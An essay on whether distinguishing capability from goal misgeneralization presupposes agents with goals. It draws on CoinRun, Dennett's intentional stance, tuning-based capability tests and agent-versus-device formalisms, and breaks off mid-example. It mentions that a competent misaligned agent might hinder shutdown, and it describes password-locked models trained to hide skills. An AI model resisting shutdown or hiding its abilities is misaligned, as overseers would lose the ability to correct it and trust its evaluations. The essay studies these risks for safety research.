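# Does the Distinction Between Capability and Goal Misgeneralization Presuppose Agents with Goals?

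## The two kinds of failure and the question about goals

A machine-learning system can do well in training and then do badly in new situations. AI safety researchers sort such failures into two kinds. In capability misgeneralization, the system stops acting competently. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent, but its competence serves an aim its designers did not intend.

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode, and no reward for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable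 places, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare the moved-coin failure with a different failure in the same game. When they changed the contrast of the agent's visual input, its capabilities from training no longer carried over. It is very tempting to explain the moved-coin failure by saying that the agent has acquired a new aim, but nobody is tempted to say that of an agent that can't make out the screen.

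One agent can show both failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left the view alone but replaced the expert with a bot that always takes a wrong order, the agent followed that bot faithfully, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating. This competent failure was the worse of the two, because it took the agent's reward well below zero, while an agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends up with 0 or 1.

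### Some definitions

The policy is the function from observations to actions that training produces. The reward is a real number that the environment returns at each step, given by a function R: S × A × S → ℝ of the state, the action and the next state. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those afterwards, such as a moved coin or a flipped picture.

Capability misgeneralization, which some papers call capability generalization failure, occurs when a policy fails after a shift because it no longer acts competently. Langosco and colleagues informally define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the agent gets low reward after the shift because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′ instead of R. R is the intended goal, which the designers wanted and, in these cases, correctly rewarded. The word "appears" is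 important, since R′ is the behavioural goal, which an observer attributes to the policy because it describes and predicts what the policy does.

Neither failure comes from a badly written reward. When designers reward the wrong thing, the system scores well while behaving in a way they don't want. But the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on, so the reward function doesn't need repair. Langosco and colleagues instead varied the training levels, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of them made the agents far better at going for it.

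Anyone who has to sort failures will need a rule like theirs, which counts a run as a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. But they counted deaths and stalls on the training levels, and missed coins on the levels with the coin moved. The deaths and stalls therefore measure how well the agent learned to play in the first place. The runs that reached the end with the coin moved are the evidence that its skill survived the shift, since an agent can't get there without clearing the obstacles.

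One could also describe the same runs as an ordinary capability failure, because the agent never learned to find a coin that lies anywhere but the far right. Most people who watch the agent play find it more natural to say that it has the wrong goal. Whether that is also more correct depends on what counts as a goal.

### Where the distinction came from

The distinction presupposed goals in its earliest explicit form. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) considers the special case in which training produces a network that itself searches over possible outputs or plans and picks those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

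Their toy example is a maze in which every door is red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training, a reward for reaching something red would have had the same value in every case. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may reliably go to the blue door or reliably go to the red objects. In the second case, they write, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not."

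Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, developed the remark into a framework a couple of months later. People usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well a system keeps working in new situations. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A system can break, or it can competently achieve something other than what it was trained for. Mikulik judged competent failure more dangerous because a capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down, so for some systems one might prefer total confusion in new situations to competence aimed at the wrong thing. Mikulik conceded that nobody had an obvious way to measure either axis. A commenter asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. One answer was a robot that plans by search and does badly in a new domain because the search is too hard. The commenter was not immediately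 satisfied, and the question has persisted.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger (2020) made the distinction less dependent on mesa-optimizers. He defined "objective robustness" and "capability robustness" by the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve, regardless of its internal workings. Shah commented that he expected no clear divide between the two. Koch, Langosco and others first published the CoinRun experiments in 2021 as demonstrations of "objective robustness failures". Shah then proposed the name "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it for the conference version of their paper, partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards.

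Recent papers still use the distinction, but they base it on quite different things. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a short proof that goal misgeneralization can happen. It considers two goals, U and Ũ, for which exactly the same policies are optimal in every training situation, and supposes that in some other situation the best policies for Ũ do very badly by U. An agent that capably pursues Ũ everywhere will then look faultless when trained on U, so the training process may well return it, and it will fail once the other situation arises. But the proof starts from an agent that pursues Ũ, and doesn't show how to tell whether a given policy is such an agent.

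*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies goal misgeneralization by behaviour. Its experiments use levels where the intended goal conflicts with a proxy that matched it in training. If a policy does badly on the intended goal in these levels but still achieves the proxy goal, it has kept enough capability to count as a case of goal misgeneralization. In one environment, where the agent needs keys to open chests, a proxy goal was hard to define, so the experimenters counted the keys in the agent's inventory instead. Since at most three chests are in reach, carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent is too interested in keys.

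*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planning agents that propose explicit targets and evaluate them before acting. It accepts the capability/goal split as a sensible abstraction "from a behavioral standpoint" but does not build on it. Judging whether a target is reachable draws on the agent's capabilities, and an agent that judges this better will also favour fewer bad targets, so one fix reduces both kinds of failure. This is a little surprising in agents whose targets are so easy to identify.

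### Dennett's intentional stance

Even if nobody has found such an aim inside the CoinRun agent, an observer might be justified in saying that it aims to reach the end of the level. The usual justification in this literature comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

- From the physical stance, one works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner is doing this in a small way.
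- From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its design is for. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. (Pump the clock full of liquid helium and it is back to physics.)
- From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. The chess computer won't take the knight, because it can see that this would cost it a rook.

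*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (Koch, 2021), a summary of Dennett for AI researchers, applies his three stances to a housekeeping robot. We can describe the robot in terms of its gears (the physical stance), its processor and memory or its user interface (the design stance), or its beliefs and goals (the intentional stance).

One worry is that the intentional stance works on anything. Dennett raises it himself with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett replies that this attribution yields no prediction we did not already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Hubinger and colleagues make nearly the same point about a bottle cap. It is true but useless to say that the cap maximizes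 the objective "1 if it does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise".

Where the stance does give new predictions, Dennett thinks the attribution is justified. On his view, to have beliefs and desires just is to be a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts. He uses a story about Martians to answer the objection that goals are only a convenience for observers who don't know enough physics. The Martians can compute every particle on Wall Street, so they predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. For Dennett, we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter.

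Koch concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system "is" an agent. Dennett's own wording is more realist, since he calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. The difference matters little for sorting failures, because both make predictive success the test and treat questions about internal machinery as secondary. Koch has also said that "behavioural objective" in the 2021 experiments meant a goal under the intentional stance.

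Dennett concedes that two rival interpretations of a system may be about equally good, and better than any others. He thinks this possibility is practically negligible for human beings, because we do so many things in such varied surroundings that few interpretations fit all of it. But a thermostat's mechanism can also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it is connected to different inputs and outputs, so little in it makes its "belief" a belief about heat. The CoinRun agent seems much closer to the thermostat than to us, so the concession matters more here than it did for Dennett. "Reach the end of the level", "keep moving right" and "get to the wall" all fit the agent's behavior on the ordinary test levels, and Langosco and colleagues had to alter the wall to tell the last two apart.

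### What "has a goal" may mean

Whether the distinction presupposes agents with goals depends on which of three claims "it has a goal" is making.

Saying that a policy has a goal may mean that it has an internal goal, one that is represented inside the system and helps cause its actions. Hubinger and colleagues had this meaning in mind. They define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs rather than by its behaviour. In CoinRun, having an internal goal would mean that something in the network represents the end of the level and steers the agent there. Langosco and colleagues do not require such a goal for a failure to count as goal misgeneralization. They hold that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and they do not claim to have shown mesa-optimization in their agents.

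Attributing a goal to a system may mean that its behaviour is better described as an agent's than as a rule's. For example, "it is trying to reach the end of the level" would be compared with something like "it moves right, and jumps when there is an obstacle". Langosco and colleagues build this comparison into their formal definition, which asks whether a goal or a fixed rule makes the observed behaviour more probable. The claim that a system has a goal can then be tested without examining the network's internals, and it is false if the rule makes the behaviour more probable. Does someone have to show that the goal makes the behaviour more probable before calling a failure goal misgeneralization?

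Saying that a model has a goal may also mean only that its behaviour fits some task. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, without further training or prompting. They cite the intentional stance as their inspiration and say explicitly that the model need not represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. Several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent has a goal in this sense, since it is good at reaching the end of levels. The definition alone would allow trivial tasks, so for their examples they require a non-trivial task on which the model scores near the optimum. The remaining question is whether "goal" then means anything more than "another task that the model happens to do well".

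One of these claims can be true of a system while the other is false. A policy of cue-and-response rules might fit a task very well without any internal goal. Dennett also distinguishes the empirical claim that there is a real pattern in behaviour from the empirical claim that a similar pattern inside the head produces it, so one can doubt the inner pattern without doubting the outer one.

Someone with a failed system to classify meets these questions in the course of four steps:

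1. Test the capability. After the shift, can the policy still do what the intended task requires? If it can't, the failure is one of capability, and on the face of it no question about goals has come up.
2. Attribute a goal. Find something that the behaviour after the shift serves well, and check whether naming it predicts more than a plain rule would.
3. Compare rivals. Other goals may fit the same behaviour, and so may the intended goal pursued with some systematic mistake.
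4. Look inside. See whether anything in the network represents the attributed goal, and whether changing it changes what the policy does.

Only the last step needs access to the network's internals. A judge without that access can still say which goal best predicts the behaviour, but cannot directly check whether the network represents that goal.

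## Testing whether the capability survived

A policy is always competent at something in particular, and someone has to specify what that is. The sphere-visiting agent with the flipped view was very good at staying near the top of the map, but nobody counts that as a surviving capability because nobody wanted an agent to do that.

This test needs a goal only as a standard for scoring, and the judge supplies it. To find out whether an agent can still visit spheres in the right order, the judge has to know the right order and how to score the visits. The agent itself may have no goal. One can check in the same way whether a pocket calculator still divides correctly after being dropped.

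Whether an agent counts as still capable can depend on the task used to test it, though. With the coin moved, the CoinRun agent passes if the task is to get through the level alive and fails if the task is to find the coin. Settling such cases requires knowing both what the agent did and what it could easily have done.

### Quick tuning

Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task in a given setting if it "can be quickly tuned" to do the task well there. "Quickly" means compared with learning the same task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. They stress that this definition is provisional and hope someone will find a better one.

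They then add a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if, after the shift, the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. Its behaviour must also be consistent with some other goal. If the model could not have pursued the intended goal, it is a capability failure, however purposeful the behaviour looks. Langosco and colleagues require only that the policy acts in a goal-directed way and gets low reward.

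The two definitions differ on an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing and could not have done the right one. If the CoinRun network had never learned to tell a coin from the background, it would still run to the end of the level just as well. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization. Under the stricter definition, it is a capability failure if teaching the network to find coins takes about as much training as starting from scratch.

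The agent may be unable to find coins. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, the original agent earned nearly the same reward with the coin invisible. It seems to get its occasional coins by bumping into them on the way to the end of the level. This doesn't prove that it can't find coins, since it might notice them and run past. Tuning the trained agent on a few levels with the coin moved would help show whether it can. Both groups tested a remedy, which was to vary the coin's position in the training levels, but from that we learn how to train a better agent, not what the existing one can do.

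The definition goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. It counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, or direct edits to the model get it to do the task. The technique must be one that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". This is circular as a definition of capability, because applying it requires already knowing which capabilities were latent. The comparison with learning from scratch can at least be measured.

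The Codex paper also allows capabilities to be inferred without tuning the model. If a model can do Y, and doing Y requires doing X, then the model is capable of X. But a model might do some arithmetic while making a plan and still be unable to print the sum, so this rule may credit it with a skill that nobody can get it to show.

The experiment in the same paper shows why the definition mentions a setting. The researchers wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 programming problems and put three of them in the prompt before a new problem. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after three correct solutions, and the gap grew with the size of the model. They concluded that Codex could have written better code and didn't. They acknowledged that buggy prompts might be unusual enough to leave Codex unable to write good code after them, even if it can after clean ones. They thought this unlikely to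 be a large factor, because the GitHub code in the training data contains plenty of similar mistakes. Anyone classifying a failure as capability or goal misgeneralization has to answer the same objection, and a good score from before the shift doesn't answer it.

### Following the wrong partner

The sphere-visiting agent is a good test case for the capability condition because Shah and colleagues took it from another group's work on agents that learn by watching others, rather than building it to fail. Its worlds measure 32 by 32 metres and contain obstacles and five target locations.

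In training, the expert bot was present only some of the time and could drop out partway through, so the agent learned to remember the order as well as to follow the bot. The agent also had an extra objective for predicting the bot's position, but no explicit reward for following it.

For the test, the experimenters stopped the partner from dropping out and ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. One new partner moved at random. Another was the bot that always takes a wrong order, which they call the "anti-expert". When paired with the anti-expert, the agent scored far below a random policy.

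A score that bad is evidence of skill. An agent that moves around clumsily will hit a wrong sphere occasionally, but to hit one after another it has to get around the obstacles and keep up with the bot. The agent with the flipped view did not show these abilities.

The anti-expert example does not quite satisfy the capability condition. The intended behaviour is to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the negative reward, and then explore to find the correct order. Shah and colleagues list the agent's capabilities as traversing the environment and imitating another agent, and neither of these is working out the order alone. They remark that the agent could in principle easily realize that it was visiting the wrong locations, since it observes its reward. But a policy may receive this information without being able to use it.

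The forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes a more general reason for doubt, an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about models trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. He argues that if some part of such a model never does anything in training, that part can't be intelligent. If he is right, any skill that appears after the shift must come from parts that were already active before it. The agent used following and remembering throughout training, but its partner always knew the order, so it never had to recover from a misleading partner. A judge could remove the partner from the start of the episode and see whether the agent finds the order by itself. If it does, the remaining question is whether a little training with mixed partners teaches it when to stop following.

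The flipped view raises a different problem for the definition. Turning an image the right way up is a very small change, and a little tuning might teach the agent to do it. The agent would then count as "capable" of the task in the flipped setting, although it is hopeless there without tuning. Its failure would not be goal misgeneralization, since a stuck agent isn't doing any other worthwhile task, but under the definition it wouldn't be a lack of capability either. It would still be natural to call it a capability failure, so a judge should record how the policy does after the shift both as it stands and after a little tuning.

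### Booking flights for Alice

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues give a toy example that shows exactly what tuning changes. Alice wants an AI assistant to book flights as she would. The assistant describes each flight by three features: its total cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and picks the flight with the highest sum, θᵀφ, where φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights.

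Alice's own weights are [−1, −5, −3]. She dislikes cost, dislikes night flights, and dislikes stops most of all. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her past choices and happens to settle on [1, −5, 2], which favour expensive flights at night. The example has two past choices, each among three flights:

| Choice | Cost | Stops | Night | Total with Alice's weights | Total with learned weights |
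|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Alice took this) | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second (Alice took this) | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights ranked Alice's flight first both times. She wanted to avoid a stop, and the only non-stop flights happened to leave at night. Now suppose she has two non-stop options, a day flight at a cost of 4 and a night flight at a cost of 9. Her weights score these −4 and −12, so she would fly by day, but the learned weights score them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight.

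What the assistant is capable of depends on what counts as quick tuning. Shah and colleagues call this "a thorny question" and assume, for their example, that changing the three weights counts. With Alice's weights, the assistant books the right flight, so it had the capability and this is goal misgeneralization. Weights of [1, 0, 0] would also make it pick the most expensive flight. But no weights will make it pick the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that.

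Here the tuning replaces the goal and leaves the mechanism that chooses intact. The features and the rule for picking a maximum determine what the assistant can do, while the weights determine what it uses that ability for. This is about as clear a case of a system with a goal as one could find, but it is so clear because someone designed the assistant with its capability and goal in separate places.

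### Policies that don't come apart

Does quick tuning assume that every system separates in this way? It helps to try it on two policies that nobody designed like that.

Suppose an agent has learned to get through a maze by memorising a fixed list of moves to the corner where the reward always was. When the reward is moved, the agent still walks flawlessly to the old corner. By the quick-tuning test, this is a failure of capability, although to an onlooker it looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The policy is only a list of moves, so it contains no destination that tuning could change. The agent would have to learn a new list for each new corner, which would take about as much training as learning it from scratch, so it was never capable of going anywhere else. One exception is a reward moved to a point halfway along the old path, because the agent then only has to learn to stop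 early.

Now suppose a lander follows a rule that steers by the colour of its target, which was red in training and is now blue. If the colour enters the rule at a single point, a handful of examples may be enough to change red to blue, and all the steering carries over, so the capability survived. The tuning result is the same whether the lander has "reach the red thing" as a goal or just a rule with the word "red" in it. If the response to red is instead spread over thousands of weights that also do the steering, the change may take much more tuning, even though the lander's behaviour before tuning looks the same.

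The test measures how easily one can redirect a policy's behaviour, so one can run it on any policy, including one with no separate part for an aim. This fits Shah and colleagues' definitions, on which the goals consistent with a model's behaviour are those of its capabilities that it shows without tuning. The assumption that the policy has a goal comes in afterwards, when someone reads a successful result as "the skill was there and only the goal was wrong". That reading is literally true of the flight assistant and a reasonable summary for the lander, but for policies in between it may not describe anything specific.

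### How much tuning is quick?

A judge who tunes a policy for long enough will teach it the task, and then the result doesn't show what the policy could do before. Recent work on language models distinguishes *eliciting* a skill from *teaching* it. The score before tuning can't show which one happened, because a model with a latent skill and a model without it may start with exactly the same performance.

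Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure the difference in bits. Show the model n training examples one at a time. Before each update, note how surprising the model found the correct answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. Add these numbers up. Then subtract what n new examples would cost the finished model:

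EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the surprise at example i, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. The difference is the excess description length, or EDL. It estimates how much the model learned from the training data that also helps with new examples. If the labels are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at predicting new ones, so the EDL is about zero.

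Eliciting should then take few bits relative to the improvement, and teaching should take many. One of their illustrations shows why a single example can be enough. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might properly answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". The model could already give all of these answers, so the example only has to show which kind is wanted. This is very close to setting the weights of Alice's assistant.

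The shape of the curve matters as well as the total. When training elicits a skill the model already has, each additional example contributes less than the one before, whereas the contribution per example may rise at first if training is teaching the skill, as the model learns the components it needs. A model may also have to learn the format of the answers, which is quick to learn, so an early improvement may have little to do with the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

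They also preview a companion paper's finding that training a model in multiplication beforehand turned a task that had needed teaching into one that needed only eliciting, and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Whether a skill counts as latent thus depends on what related things the model has learned, and can be a matter of degree.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead of bits. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. Ten parameters seem too few to hold a new skill, so recovery at the low end looks like good evidence of eliciting. But recovery rises with the number of trained parameters along a smooth logistic curve, which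 has no point that separates eliciting from teaching.

Neither measure sets a threshold for what counts as "quick". EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons are fair only if the algorithm stays the same. It covers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees correct answers, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further development. This limits its use here, because the CoinRun agent and the sphere-visiting agent both learned by reinforcement. For such agents, it is probably more practical to train a fresh network on the same few episodes. If the fresh network learns the skill about as fast as the original agent did during tuning, the tuning taught the skill.

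Tuning can also miss a skill that is there. To find out how often, researchers have trained models to hide a known skill unless the prompt contains a password, then tried to recover it without the password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the skill, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more techniques on such models. According to a forum summary, fine-tuning worked best, putting a few examples in the prompt worked tolerably well, and steering the model's internal activations was not effective.

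These results are reassuring about fine-tuning with good demonstrations, and they suggest that failing to elicit a skill with prompts alone is weak evidence that the skill is gone. But tests on models known to have the skill can only show when a technique misses it, not when a technique teaches something new. Mistaking a newly taught skill for one that survived would make a capability failure look like goal misgeneralization.

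### Trying again instead of tuning

One way to test for a capability without teaching it is to let the policy try the task many times without further training. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for the chance p that a model solves a problem in one attempt, and "capability" for whether it can generate a correct answer at all. In practice, a model counts as capable if p exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

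*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that a model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. That is above the threshold at which the other paper would call the model capable, so the failures don't rule out capability by that standard.

Repeated attempts are most useful for telling a lost skill from an unreliable one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. In the original environment, a model solves nine tasks every time and the tenth never. After the environment changes, it might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, which means it has lost three tasks. Or it might solve the same nine tasks as before, but each only on some of the four attempts, which means it has kept its skills but become less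 reliable. The average pass rate would fall in both cases.

For a suspected wrong goal, though, counting successes can understate or overstate what a policy is able to do. A policy that reliably follows the anti-expert may never visit the spheres in the right order, however often it tries, even if a little tuning would make it do so. The CoinRun agent will collect some coins if it plays enough levels, but it does about as well when the coin is invisible, so those successes are very little evidence that it can look for one.

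## Testing whether the policy is better described as an agent or as a rule

A system can be skilful even if it is not very useful to describe it as wanting anything. A robot vacuum that turns whenever it bumps into something may cover a floor very well, but the rule "turn at obstacles" predicts its path better than any statement about its aims.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares describing a policy as an agent with describing it as a rule. They adapted it from an earlier paper, which is the source of most of its strengths and weaknesses.

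### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and asks whether the outputs are more probable when the system is described as a device or as an agent. The observer describes it as a device by stating its outputs directly as a function of its inputs, or as an agent by stating a goal and working out what a roughly rational pursuer of that goal would do.

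A falling stone counts as a device because Newtonian physics directly gives its path, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network therefore counts as an agent in this scheme even if it only reacts, and this classification doesn't require finding a goal inside it.

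The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, so the calculation averages over all the candidates:

M_dev(τ) = Σ_d w_d · P(τ | d)

M_agt(τ) = Σ_u w_u · P(τ | u)

Here τ is the observed trajectory, d is a device, u is a goal, and w is the weight that the observer gives to each candidate beforehand. The weights in each line add up to 1. These averages are the device mixture and the agent mixture. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between agents and devices, so Bayes' rule gives

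P(agent | τ) = M_agt(τ) / (M_agt(τ) + M_dev(τ))

A larger class of candidates is penalized because its prior weight is spread over more of them. If a thousand goals have equal weight and only one fits the trajectory, the agent mixture assigns the trajectory about a thousandth of the probability that this goal does.

Real systems make mistakes, so each candidate also has an error rate ε. An agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. The observer doesn't know ε either and averages over values from 0 to 1.

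Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could use the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The scores are negative logarithms of probability, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored 18.0 and the agent description 37.5, where lower is better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description scored 11.3 and the device description 18.2, which is odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of the agent description. When it followed the walls, the device description scored much better. A rule for turning when there is a wall in front covers everything the triangle does in that case, so there is no need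 to say that it wants to avoid walls.

A system can be better described as an agent even when it acts inefficiently. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent description still fit better than the device description, because a device would have been very unlikely to reach it. A system that changes goals can also be better described as an agent, but only if the observer has allowed for such changes. On one path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to another. Lower scores are better, and agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 on this path, compared with 64.5 for devices and 30.3 for agents that could occasionally switch goals.

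So the verdict on the same path depends on which agents the observer considers and how the descriptions are weighted. In the most general version of the theory, the weight of a description halves with each additional bit of program needed to write it down. But a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions is itself a device. Anything the observer can describe as an agent can therefore also be described as a device with a fixed number of extra bits, and the agent description's advantage can never exceed that number. If the observer also penalizes devices for computing time, everything may look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing agents in that case, for instance by counting the length of a goal's description twice. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

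### The formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues replace the balloons with a space of reward functions R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The η terms are the prior weights. The probability of a trajectory given a device is the chance that running the device in the environment produces it. For agents, a popular model makes the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely. One could instead train a reinforcement-learning algorithm on R and see how often it produces τ, which would be closer to how real policies come about but is intractable in practice.

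Their Definition 2.1 then says that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if two things are true in the new environment:

1. Its reward is low.
2. p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), on average over the trajectories that the policy produces there.

The second condition is that the test favors the agent description when both descriptions have equal prior probability. If both conditions hold, the observer can then work out which goal the policy seems to have by weighting each R by η_agt(R) and by how well R predicts the trajectory.

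This definition presupposes a goal, but only in the sense that the goal must predict behaviour better than a rule does. AlphaGo's policy network could meet this condition.

In their slides, Langosco and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as the failure of a policy that is capable and goal-directed. The definition has no separate condition for capability, so a single comparison is used to decide both whether the policy is competent and whether it has a goal. This works in clear cases, because a policy that stumbles around fits no goal well, while one that heads straight for the same spot from any starting point fits a goal very well.

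The definition doesn't cover a competent policy that follows a simple rule. The rule predicts the policy's behavior better than the goal does, so the failure is not goal misgeneralization. But the policy is still competent, so it is odd to call this a capability failure. A judge with only these two labels would have to group the policy with the agent that can't make out the screen.

The formal conditions can also be met by a policy whose goal hasn't misgeneralized. Suppose a policy still pursues the intended goal but takes such a roundabout route that it earns little reward. It meets both conditions, because its reward is low and it is better described as an agent than as a device. The informal definition excludes this case by requiring that the policy appear to optimize a different reward. A judge who uses the formal version should therefore check that the inferred goal isn't the intended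 one.

### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures for four kinds of trajectory in a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Lower scores are again better.

| Case | What the walker does | Agent score | Device score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Takes the shortest path to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest path to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
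| Capability failure | Moves mostly at random from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The verdicts are the ones they wanted, but they scripted these trajectories rather than training a policy. The walker with the wrong goal never makes a mistake. The incapable walker is meant to imitate a policy that has memorised one route. It moves at random for up to 50 steps, and if it crosses that route, it follows the route to the end.

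Guessing 50 moves picked at random from four directions gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The devices scored 69, so they did no better than guessing, and they won only because the agents did slightly worse, at 72. The same thing happened when Orseau and colleagues made their triangle move at random for 100 steps. The devices scored 141.6 and the agents 144.1, while guessing would have scored 138.6.

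A verdict of "device" can therefore mean either that some rule explains the behaviour or that nothing does. The definition does not distinguish these cases, although we would expect the first from a competent rule-follower and the second from a policy that has lost its competence. A judge can tell them apart by comparing the device score with the score for guessing. For example, a rule does explain the behaviour of the triangle that ran in circles, since the device score for its 25 steps was 18.0 and guessing would have scored 34.7.

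The comparison also favoured the agents. They know their row and column, while a device detects only whether the cell it is facing is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. If a rule fixes one of four moves for each of these, there are 256 rules, and none of them can bring a walker from every starting point to one particular empty cell. So no device offered a serious alternative description of the walker with the wrong goal. The check did not include the disputed case, which is a competent policy that a rule in the device class can describe.

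### Two walkers in a corridor

The following example, set in a smaller world, shows how much the result depends on the choice of devices. It does not come from any of these papers, and its numbers were calculated for this reference.

In a hypothetical corridor of 21 cells, numbered from left to right, a walker moves one cell left or right at a time. After a distribution shift, two walkers each make two runs of ten moves. Each walker starts each run facing the direction it is about to move, and both earn low reward.

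- Walker A goes from cell 1 to cell 11, and then from cell 21 to cell 11.
- Walker B goes from cell 1 to cell 11, and then from cell 11 to cell 21.

A seems to have the goal of being in the middle. B, a stripped-down version of the CoinRun agent, may have the goal of reaching the right-hand end, or it may just go right.

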